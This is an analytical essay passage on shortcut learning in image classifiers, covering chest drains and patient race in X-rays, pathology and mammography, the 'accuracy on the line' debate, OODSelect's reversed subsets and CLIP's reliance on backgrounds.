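In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), classifiers gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with drains, in both data sets and both sexes. They did so even among patients without a pneumothorax, for whom a larger or clearer collapse cannot be the reason. But the paper also reports that the worst-classified groups of healthy patients had fewer drains than average and the worst-classified groups of sick patients had more. Reliance on drains should produce the opposite pattern, so it may not fully explain the errors. Erasing only the drain from an image would be a more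 direct test.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* cites earlier work by Oakden-Rayner that found positive pneumothorax labels on images taken after treatment. If the lung has already re-expanded, the drain may be the only visible sign that matches the label. A classifier that relies on the drain is then marked correct, while one that relies on the lung is marked wrong. The paper therefore repeats its main analysis on a collection in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax.

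### Race in X-rays

Some possible shortcuts come from the patients. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally think is impossible. Their three main chest X-ray collections covered about 209,000 patients. They also tried to predict race from other information, to check whether the networks were relying on something obvious. The table gives results for identifying Black patients.

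| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, same collection as in training | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.64–0.65 |

The networks also predicted race well at other hospitals, so a marker or machine specific to one hospital is an unlikely explanation. In most cases, they did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They still predicted race well after one kind of filtering, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. The researchers could not identify the feature responsible, which makes it hard to remove information about race from the images before training.

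One of their results fits less well with the others. When they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of disease, its AUC was 0.75. Balancing may have left fewer images to learn from, but the result means disease could still be a partial explanation.

Results for heart ultrasound were different. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos at more than one institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well, and the experiments suggested that these predictions relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Networks may therefore recognize race directly in some kinds of image and only by proxy in others.

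### Why encoding an attribute does not prove its use

A network encodes an attribute if someone can read the attribute from the network's internal numbers. Gichoya and colleagues showed that X-rays contain information about race and that networks can learn to extract it. They trained their networks to predict race, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a network trained to find disease uses race to do so. They acknowledge that they did not establish new performance disparities, but they also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability", which goes beyond their experiments.

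A simple case shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a network summarizes each X-ray as a list of numbers z and computes a disease score by multiplying these by weights w and adding up the products. If two groups of otherwise similar patients differ in z by an average amount v, then

difference in disease score = w · v

Anyone can identify a patient's group from z if v is large compared with the variation between patients. But if the weights are zero wherever the groups differ, or if the weighted differences cancel out, w · v is zero and the group has no effect on the average score.

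Unequal performance between groups doesn't prove that a classifier uses group membership either. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* points out that the gap may come from differences in the groups' mix of cases. If one group has more cases of a disease that is hard to see, a classifier will make more errors on that group even if it ignores group membership. The study therefore sampled the same combinations of findings and labels for every group.

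Equal AUCs do not guarantee fairness. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, a standard network recognized healthy X-rays with an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 for white, Asian, Black, female and male patients in one large collection. But a group's AUC depends only on how the network ranks patients within that group. If a network added the same amount to the "healthy" score of every Black patient, the AUC for Black patients would not change, but at a fixed threshold the network would miss more of those who were ill. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues that found this type of error in chest X-ray models, which wrongly classified more Black patients and more women as healthy than white patients and men.

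In 2023, Brown and colleagues proposed a way to test whether a network that encodes an attribute such as age also uses it as a shortcut. They gave a network two outputs, one for the disease and one for the attribute, both computed from the same internal numbers. By rewarding or penalizing the encoding of age during training, they produced a series of networks that did the same medical task but encoded age to different degrees. For each one, they measured how well age could be predicted and how much performance differed between age groups. If the performance gap grows as the encoding gets stronger, the network is probably using age as a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, its cause is probably something else, such as noisier labels or harder cases in one group.

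This test improves on comparing existing models because the researchers change the encoding themselves. The change is still less precise than swapping a marker. Age alters the bones and lungs, and some of the same changes may be signs of disease, so a network that has to discard age may also lose useful medical information. Anyone using the test therefore has to track overall accuracy as well as the gap. Brown and colleagues applied it to X-rays and skin images and found that, in some cases, shortcuts did not cause the unequal performance, so removing the attribute would not have helped.

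In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues examined whether corrections made at one hospital would work at others. They studied six collections of chest X-rays, as well as skin and eye images, and found that disease classifiers used demographic shortcuts. Correction methods could largely close the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at new sites. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at those sites.

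A plausible reason is that a correction balances a classifier's errors for one hospital's patients, machines and disease rates, which may all differ at another hospital. A hospital that adopts a corrected classifier would therefore have to measure the gaps again on its own patients.

### Tissue slides and mammograms

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory stains and scans. Stains and scanners vary between laboratories, so a slide image contains traces of where it was made, as an X-ray does. In 2025, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many slides as a base for classifiers. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre that a slide came from. The researchers also devised an index that exceeds one when biological features outweigh features of the medical centre. Only one model scored above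 one, and only slightly.

They also looked at the mistakes of classifiers built on these models. When a classifier got the cancer type wrong, it tended to have confused the slide with others from the same centre. This connects the signature to actual errors, which testing only whether the models encode it could not do. How often such errors would occur in a hospital depends on how closely cancer type and centre are linked in the classifier's training data.

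For mammograms, the evidence is thinner. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, developed a method for a type of network that divides an image into 196 small patches. They remove one patch at a time and record how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls. Then they compare the patches outside the object with those inside it:

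score = largest fall from a patch outside / largest fall from a patch inside

A score above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the object. The network can process an incomplete set of patches, so the researchers don't have to replace the missing ones with noise or black.

Kang and colleagues applied the method to three networks they had trained to classify breast masses in VinDr-Mammo, a public collection of mammograms. They report that the networks performed close to the best published results. The influential patches were inside the breast in some images and outside it in others, for example in fatty tissue of the chest. They give examples of both but don't report how often each occurred or whether the high-scoring images had more errors.

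The researchers also say they have not checked their scores against known spurious cues. For the mammograms, they counted the whole breast as the relevant area, so the score would miss a shortcut inside it, such as a metal clip left by an earlier biopsy. A high score could also come from a single patch outside the breast that had little effect on the answer, if the patches inside had even less. The examples give developers a reason to test these networks by altering the tissue outside the breast, but they don't show that this tissue would cause a wrong diagnosis for any patient.

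## Whether higher test accuracy hides the harm

The medical studies mostly tested a few networks at a time on data from a new hospital. Sceptics can cite much larger comparisons, some with hundreds of networks, in which the networks that score highest on the original test set usually score highest on new data too. This pattern is hard to explain if high scores come from cues that fail elsewhere.

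### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on new images from the training source (in-distribution accuracy) on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on images from a different source (out-of-distribution accuracy) on the vertical axis.

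The points fall close to a straight line if both axes use a probit scale. This scale replaces an accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the scale stretches out the differences near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on original data) + b

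The table gives some of the results. R² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Training images | New images | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the original collection | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
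| Camera traps (networks pretrained on ImageNet) | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps (networks trained from scratch) | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10 and several other data sets, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. For the satellite images, the vertical axis shows accuracy in the worst region of the world, so the line cannot be a result of averaging over regions. Networks trained from scratch on camera-trap images fit the line much less closely.

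The sceptical argument is that if networks differ in how much they use a shortcut that helps on the original source but misleads elsewhere, those that use it most should have the highest in-distribution accuracy and the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy. The line relating the two accuracies should therefore fall. Since it usually rises, such shortcuts would seem to be rare or too weak to matter. A developer who wants a classifier to work in new places could then just try to raise its ordinary test score.

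Other results fit this view. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well across seven datasets as the best methods designed to make classifiers work on data from unfamiliar sources. When Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds, the more accurate networks were less easily misled.

### What a rising line leaves open

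A rising line means that networks with higher accuracy on the original data also tend to have higher accuracy on the new data, but it doesn't mean that any of them is good enough. If a = 1 and b = −1 (invented values), a network with 90% accuracy on the original data gets 61% on the new data, and one with 95% gets 74%. The second network is better on both datasets, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of the new images.

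A developer also needs labelled images from the new source to find out where the line lies. Researchers have proposed ways to predict accuracy without labels, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of these methods on 29 data sets. The methods worked on artificial corruptions such as added noise, but they did not work well on natural differences between sources.

A more basic limit is that Miller and colleagues' comparisons were not designed to reveal a shortcut that all the models share. Within each comparison, the models learned the task from the same data, so they were all exposed to the same spurious correlations. If they all depend on a watermark to about the same degree, it lowers their accuracy on new data by a similar amount, and the models with higher test accuracy still do better there. Zech and colleagues varied the training data instead, and found that a closer link between hospital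 and pneumonia raised scores on the training hospitals but tended to lower them in Indiana.

Networks can also differ in two ways at once. A better network may recognize the object more reliably and also make more use of the cue. Take two invented networks and a new source where the cue misleads in 20% of images:

| | Cue matches (80% of images) | Cue misleads (20%) | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|
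| Network A, 90% on the original data | 88% | 60% | 82.4% |
| Network B, 95% on the original data | 95% | 45% | 85.0% |

Network B is more accurate on both sources, but it makes more errors where the cue misleads. A plot of average accuracy would show only the improvement.

### Where the line falls

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions themselves. One was Camelyon17, a collection of small images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, which a classifier sorts by whether they contain tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

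Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked at this case more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting points and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, repeating this ten times to get 1,000 classifiers. When they plotted the classifiers from each starting network separately, higher accuracy at the training hospitals went with lower accuracy at the new one in nearly all cases. The pattern was sometimes visible only on close inspection because accuracy at the training hospitals varied little.

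To get a wider range of classifiers, they trained 24 copies of the last layer together and penalized similarity between them:

total loss = classification loss + λ × similarity of the copies

Two copies count as similar if their answers depend on the same features in the same way. The penalty therefore pushes each copy to rely on something different, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With these classifiers, accuracy at the new hospital clearly rose with accuracy at the training hospitals up to a point, then fell.

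The choice of models can hide such a pattern. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers given ten passes of ordinary training, with all ten starting networks together, the falling trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found the same band and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Teney and colleagues make a similar complaint about *Spawrious*, the benchmark of dogs on different backgrounds. Its developers tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy and then reported that this accuracy had no relation to out-of-distribution accuracy. But the tuned methods all scored 98% to 99% on the original data, so there was almost no variation in which to detect a relation.

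Teney and colleagues found inverse relations to varying extents on four of five further data sets. Two of the four are weaker evidence about natural cues in images, because researchers deliberately created the correlation in one, Waterbirds, and the other consists of text. Teney and colleagues also cite Kaplun and colleagues, who had earlier found a subset of CIFAR images on which classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy did worse.

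They argue that the pattern depends on how much the data change. With a small change, nearly every useful feature stays useful and the line rises. With a larger one, some features become misleading, and the line may break up or fall. With an extreme change, no model does well and the line is flat. They prove part of this for linear models. If a feature's relation to the answer changes enough between sources, adding that feature lowers the model's error on the original source and raises it on the new one.

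The proof shows that a shortcut can produce a falling line, but not that every falling line comes from a shortcut, and Teney and colleagues did not identify the feature responsible on Camelyon17. They show that the line does not always rise, but say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are. The trade-off can be avoided, since other methods that use extra knowledge about the task have beaten their classifiers at both the training hospitals and the new one.

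### Test sets that preserve the correlation

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, accept that networks with higher accuracy on the original data also tend to have higher accuracy on most standard sets of new data, but dispute the sceptics' conclusion. They argue that most of these sets do not change the spurious correlation in a way that would harm a network that relies on it. Such a network can then do well on the new data, and the test does not show how it would perform if the correlation broke.

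Some researchers call a test set misspecified when a spurious correlation in the training data also holds in the test set. X-rays of collapsed lungs from a second hospital would be an example, because chest drains are common there too.

An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one condition for a useful test: the spurious correlation must reverse in the new data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. In the later paper, Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions that they describe as necessary and sufficient for a test to reveal reliance on spurious features. When these conditions hold, the strong positive relation between the two accuracies disappears.

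The invented bird classifier from earlier shows why a moderate change in the correlation is not enough. Its accuracy was about 98.1% − m × 21.6 percentage points, where m is the share of birds on the "wrong" background. Suppose a second classifier ignores the background and is 93% accurate at any m. In the training data, where m is 5%, the classifier with the shortcut is four points more accurate. If m triples to 15% in the new data, its accuracy is still higher, at 94.9%. It falls below 93% only when m passes about 24%. A developer who compared the two on a test set with an m of 15% would therefore choose the one with the shortcut, even though the correlation had changed.

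*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods tested on Colored MNIST had high accuracy on the two versions of the data in which colour usually matches the class, but did badly on the one in which the link is reversed. Testing only on the first two versions would not have revealed the problem.

Salaudeen and colleagues then audited the data sets in two widely used suites, DomainBed (which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built) and WILDS (the source of the satellite, camera-trap and tissue data above). Most showed accuracy on the line, which by their criterion makes them unsuitable for testing whether a method removes shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* lists the few that meet the conditions and suggests looking for more in natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that suddenly change which features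 go together. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the researchers also advise against averaging results across data sets, because the average can hide the few where a method fails.

Work from other groups supports this. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already distinguished two kinds of change. In one, the new images contain features that the training images lack, such as a different drawing style. In the other, the same features appear but their correlation with the class changes. Shortcuts cause harm mainly through this second kind. The paper noted that extensive research had gone into data sets dominated by the first kind, and that the second had drawn attention only recently.

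*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests another reason why special methods don't beat ordinary training on DomainBed. According to its theory, methods for removing a spurious feature work best when the feature is simple and its correlation changes strongly, as in Colored MNIST or Waterbirds. In DomainBed the changes are subtler and involve many features at once. The special methods may therefore fail to remove a shortcut that is present, so their poor results don't show that there is no shortcut.

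This reply is a convincing criticism of the tests, but it doesn't show how to identify good ones. Even if every test with a strong rising line is bad, a test without one may be bad too. Miller and colleagues' line also broke down when they added a certain kind of random noise to CIFAR-10 images, and that noise has nothing to do with a misleading cue. A researcher who simply picks data sets without a rising line may end up studying blurred or noisy pictures.

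The other limit concerns how often shortcuts do harm. The standard test sets include new cameras, later years and other hospitals, which are changes that users meet. If correlations rarely reverse in these sets, a sceptic can argue that they may rarely reverse in use either. Nobody collected the sets as a representative sample of real use, so they can't settle the question. But even if the sets are misspecified, that doesn't show that shortcuts do harm.

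### Searching for images on which better networks do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, that the harm is already present in the standard test sets but disappears in the average. They developed an algorithm, OODSelect, to look for it.

The algorithm needs many networks with the same training data. For each one, the researchers record the in-distribution accuracy and whether it classified each new image correctly. The answers form a table Z with one row per network and one column per image, where Z_ij is 1 if network i got image j right and 0 otherwise. A selection vector s contains a 1 for each image to keep and a 0 for each image to leave out. If s keeps S images, then

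accuracy of network i on the selection = (1/S) · Σ over images j of Z_ij · s_j

OODSelect looks for the selection of size S that makes the correlation between this accuracy and in-distribution accuracy as low as possible, with both on the probit scale. An invented case with six images shows the idea:

| Network | In-distribution accuracy | Images 1–4 | Images 5–6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
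| A | 80% | 0 right | 2 right | 33% |
| B | 85% | 2 right | 1 right | 50% |
| C | 90% | 4 right | 0 right | 67% |

The better network does better over all six images but worse on images 5 and 6, which the algorithm would choose for S = 2.

With 70,000 images there are far too many possible selections to try. The researchers therefore let each entry of s take any value between 0 and 1, so that a standard optimization algorithm can adjust all the entries gradually. It minimizes

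correlation + λ · (S − Σ s_j)²

The second term penalizes selections of the wrong size. The researchers repeat this for many values of S to see how large a subset can be before the negative correlation disappears.

They trained up to 4,200 networks per data set and counted a relation as reversed if the correlation was below −0.3. The table shows the largest subset of each data set that met this criterion.

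| Task and new source | New images | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, a fifth collection after training on four | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday photographs), a fourth collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camera traps, one new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
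| PACS (objects in several art styles), sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The most striking result is for chest X-rays, where the task was to decide whether an image shows any abnormality. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the whole new collection, a clear case of accuracy on the line, but −0.60 on the selected 55,000 images. For the camera traps, which use *Terra Incognita*'s images, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a selection of 1,000. The results were much weaker for sketches, where the correlation was 0.81 on the full set and already near zero when the selection reached 60% of the images.

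### What the reversed subsets prove

The obvious objection is that finding a reversal is unsurprising, because the algorithm searches for one. With enough images, the weaker networks will get some right by chance.

Salaudeen and colleagues checked for chance patterns by choosing the images with one set of networks and measuring the correlation with another. A chance pattern in the first set should not reappear in the second. Because many of the networks had similar designs, they also repeated the check with a different family of networks in each set. This changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion. Their published example is the chest X-rays, where the effect was already strongest.

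They also compared OODSelect with simpler ways of choosing images. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that networks most often got wrong, so picking difficult images does not produce the reversal. Picking the images that looked least like the training data did not produce it either, and often left a positive correlation.

These checks make it unlikely that the search produced the reversals by chance. The reversed relation is real for this population of networks and these images, but it is less clear how much harm it represents.

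The size of a subset is a poor guide to the harm, because a correlation ignores how large the differences in accuracy are. Suppose better networks do worse on 5,000 images, and we add 50,000 images that every network gets right. Each network's accuracy on the subset rises, but the correlation stays the same on an ordinary scale (it changes somewhat on the probit scale). A subset of 55,000 X-rays with a reversed correlation may therefore contain many on which the networks hardly differ.

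The X-ray figures imply that the losses are small compared with the gains. The 16,433 unselected images make up only 23% of the collection, yet the gains on them outweigh the losses on the selected 77%. A better network must therefore gain, on average, more than three times as many percentage points on the unselected images as it loses on the selected ones. The overall average hides that loss, but it correctly shows that the better networks make fewer errors in total.

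Some public statements about the work claim more than this. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the subsets in which the correlation reverses. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation between networks, and one of −0.6 accounts for 36%, so the best network overall may be far from the worst on the subset. The paper's own wording became more cautious. The preprint states that accuracy on the line "is often" an artifact of combining different kinds of images, while Salaudeen and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings says that it "can be".

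### Whether a reversal identifies a shortcut

Even a large reversal might have a cause other than a shortcut, such as wrong labels. If an X-ray shows an abnormality but its label omits it, a network that spots the abnormality is marked wrong. Better networks would then score lower on mislabelled images without using any misleading cue. The test on the most misclassified images doesn't fully exclude this, because nearly every network gets those images wrong, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation.

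In an experiment designed for another purpose, the researchers tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, on the same subsets. These models worked "zero-shot", meaning they matched each image to a description of the classes without training on the task's own labelled images. The correlations were again strongly positive: 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on the camera traps, 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on the tumour slides.

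The better vision-language models did better on the selected images, but they too should have done worse if wrong labels were the main cause of the reversal. This suggests that the reversal comes from something networks learn when they train on the original source, possibly a shortcut. The evidence is weaker for the two medical tasks, which have only two classes. A model that can't do such a task and nearly always gives the same answer will have similar accuracy on any two sets with a similar class mix. A group of such models could therefore produce a correlation near 1 even though none of them can do the task.

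Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading these results as proof that vision-language models resist shortcuts. If the models did not train on the original source, both sets of images are new to them, and there is no reason to expect the order to reverse. But many of the images are public, so the models may have seen both sets during pretraining. In either case, the comparison does not test a move from familiar to unfamiliar data.

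To show that a particular shortcut is responsible, researchers would have to say what the selected images have in common. The paper calls its subsets "semantically coherent", but the evidence is thin. Part of the evidence is that when the researchers ran the search separately for different subset sizes, the smaller selections shared more images with the larger ones than random selections would. This shows that the algorithm is consistent, but it does not show that the images share a meaning.

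For the natural images, the researchers used one model to write captions and others to propose and rank phrases that fitted the selected images better than the other images. The phrases for the camera traps included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible but describe poor visibility more than a misleading cue. The phrases for PACS, where the new images are sketches, included "extreme weather conditions", and those for the everyday photographs of VLCS included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers judge that this approach did not give consistent results.

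The evidence is better for the X-rays because they come with information about the patients. Patients with no abnormality made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full collection, so the search had not just picked out the sick or the healthy. But the subset differed significantly from the full collection in sex, race, support devices and a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs. Support devices are an interesting candidate, given the earlier findings on chest drains. The reported rates for the lung-lining category are 68% in the subset and 61% in the full collection. The 68% can't be a share of all patients in the subset, because at most 61% of them had any abnormality, so the rates presumably cover only patients with an entry for that condition.

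From this analysis, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with lung-lining conditions or an enlarged central chest. But a difference in how common a condition is does not establish that. Researchers could test it directly by plotting the two accuracies for all patients with the condition, and only those patients, whether or not the algorithm selected them. If the line also fell for that group, they could alter the suspected cue in those X-rays and check whether the higher-scoring networks changed their answers more often, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the left–right markers.

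A hospital could use the same procedure before choosing between two classifiers. But OODSelect selects from images whose correct labels are already known, so the hospital can't use it to predict which of next month's patients will fall into a reversed subset. The hospital can still compare both classifiers in advance on a named group, such as patients without a chest drain.

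## Whether large pretrained models remove the problem

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned from a single data set of at most about a million images. Many developers now start from a model that another organization has pretrained on millions or billions of images, and either adapt it to their task or use it unchanged. If shortcuts come from narrow training data, these models should learn fewer of them.

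### Why more data might help, and why it might not

A large collection draws on many sources, so it includes ducks on ponds, in farmyards, on plates and in children's drawings. Each new context weakens the link between ducks and water. It also contains more exceptions. If 5% of polar bear photographs have no snow, a set of 100 contains five without snow, while a set of 100,000 contains 5,000, which is enough to learn from.

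*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested the effect of training on more varied image styles. The researchers trained models on captioned photographs plus different mixtures of other styles, then tested them on a style left out of training. Models that had seen more styles did better but still fell short of the best achievable performance, and adding some styles slightly lowered performance.

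The argument against scale is that photographers everywhere take similar pictures. They photograph polar bears in snow, and caption writers usually mention the bear but not the snow. If 95% of the web's polar bear photographs show snow, about 95% of those in a larger sample will too. More data removes accidental correlations, such as one photographer's signature, but not correlations that hold across the web.

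There is some evidence that different models share the same weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the images in each class by how strongly they showed the class's spurious features, then compared the accuracy of 89 models on images at the top and bottom of the ranking. The correlation of these accuracy gaps across classes averaged 0.69 between pairs of diverse models, so a class vulnerable in one model tended to be vulnerable in another. The way people usually photograph objects could explain this, but many of the models had also trained on ImageNet itself, which could produce the same pattern.

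### Pretraining and Spurious ImageNet

Spurious ImageNet, the set of photographs that show a cue without the object, allows a more direct comparison because *Spurious Features Everywhere* reports scores on it for networks of the same design with different training data. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The scores are AUCs, where 1 is perfect.

| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet |
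|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 |

With the larger training set, the chance that ConvNeXt-L ranks a photograph of the cue above one of the object fell from about 20% to 6%. It then rose to 9% after fine-tuning (further training on the 1,000-class set).

Part of the gain may come from the extra labels. Bird feeders, eucalyptus and flags are classes in ImageNet-21k, but not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A network trained on the larger set can label a feeder correctly, so it may be less likely to mistake one for a hummingbird. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes removes the feeder label, which could explain part of the loss in performance. But *Spurious Features Everywhere* reports that networks trained on ImageNet-21k still often misclassified flags as flagpoles, even though "flag" was one of their classes.

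Still larger collections did not improve the scores further. Two networks pretrained on two billion captioned web images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 0.879 and 0.912. A ResNet-50 pretrained on a billion Instagram images scored 0.850, and one trained only on ImageNet scored 0.851, though their training procedures also differed. All these models date from 2023 or earlier. The results suggest that the choice of labels matters as well as the number of images.

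### Classifying images without training on the task

A developer can avoid fine-tuning altogether by using a model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a piece of text. During pretraining on 400 million captioned images, both networks learned to give matching images and captions similar lists. To classify a bird, the developer writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the one closest to the image:

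predicted class = the y with the highest cos(image, "a photo of a y")

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A zero-shot classifier like this can't learn a shortcut from the developer's data set because it never trains on that data. But it may have learned one in pretraining, where captions that mentioned waterbirds usually came with pictures of water.

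CLIP's results on Waterbirds suggest that it relies on backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that a CLIP model recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land. The figures vary widely between versions of the model. In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026), Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues report that a larger version had higher average accuracy than a smaller one (83.7% against 68.5%) but lower worst-group accuracy (31.9% against 41.4%). Adding the background to the text descriptions lowered the larger model's worst-group accuracy to 10.4%.

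However, this benchmark may be unfair to zero-shot models. They are not given a list of which species count as waterbirds, and the word itself contains "water". Testing with species names would show more clearly whether the background misleads them.

CLIP does better than conventional classifiers on cues that researchers found in ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025), whose test included 50 cues from Spurious ImageNet, found CLIP models more robust to spurious correlations, with larger models doing better. The CLIP models had more trouble with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with writing in the picture.

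*Spuriosity Rankings* provides another comparison. Its measure of effective robustness is

accuracy on images with weak cues − β(accuracy on images with strong cues)

where β is the trend across all the models, so the result shows how much better a model does without the cues than its accuracy with them would predict. CLIP's advantage on this measure shrank considerably when the researchers kept its image network unchanged but trained a new final layer on ImageNet. A developer who adapts a robust model to a narrow data set can therefore bring a shortcut back.

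### Animals in unusual places

Tests that use spurious cues from ImageNet may make CLIP look more robust than it is, because researchers chose those cues because they mislead networks trained on ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* and built CounterAnimal to test CLIP on cues that CLIP itself had learned. The dataset contains natural photographs of animals from 45 ImageNet classes. For each animal, one group of photographs has a common background and the other has a plausible but less common one.

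A CLIP model pretrained on 400 million web images recognized the polar bear in 97.6% of about 125 photographs taken on snow, but in only 70.9% of about 110 taken on grass. The standard error of the second figure is about four points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues found accuracy drops across CLIP models with different designs and pretraining data, but the same backgrounds had little influence on networks trained on ImageNet. They also argue mathematically that training on captions as CLIP does offers no extra protection against spurious features. Larger models and better pretraining data helped.

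The comparison with ImageNet networks has the same flaw that Wang and colleagues found in earlier tests, but in the opposite direction. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that CounterAnimal separates easy from hard photographs by CLIP's own accuracy. Suppose that CLIP and an ImageNet network each misuse 100 cues and share 40 of them. A test built from CLIP's cues will contain 100 that mislead CLIP but only 40 that mislead the other network, and a test built from the other network's cues will give the reverse result. Neither test shows which model depends more on spurious cues overall.

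Agarwal and colleagues also question whether the backgrounds cause the drop. They examined a CLIP model that misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. For each error, they hid parts of the image to find the region that contributed most to the wrong answer, and checked whether it fell on the animal or the background. They attributed 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones to the background. In most of the other errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

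If these percentages are shares of the errors, as the paper's other figures imply, background errors rose from 2.0% of easy photographs to 3.4% of hard ones. That accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference, though this may be an underestimate. When a jaguar and a cheetah look almost alike, the grassland behind the animal can change the classifier's answer even if the coat contributes more to the score. Unlike mapping the important regions, swapping the backgrounds would test this.

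*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports accuracy gaps of more than five points between animals photographed against common and uncommon backgrounds for every CLIP model it tested. For two large models, the gaps were still about ten and six points after a separate program removed the background. As with the camera trap images, the photographs must therefore differ in other ways too, perhaps in the animals' poses or their distance from the camera.

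To control these differences, Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy on these 33,000 images was on average 23.8 points lower than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The average includes any loss caused by the editing itself. Editing probably caused most of the loss when Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds.

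### Testing models that answer questions

Newer multimodal models write answers to questions about images, so their errors are not limited to a fixed list of classes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations among one such model's errors.

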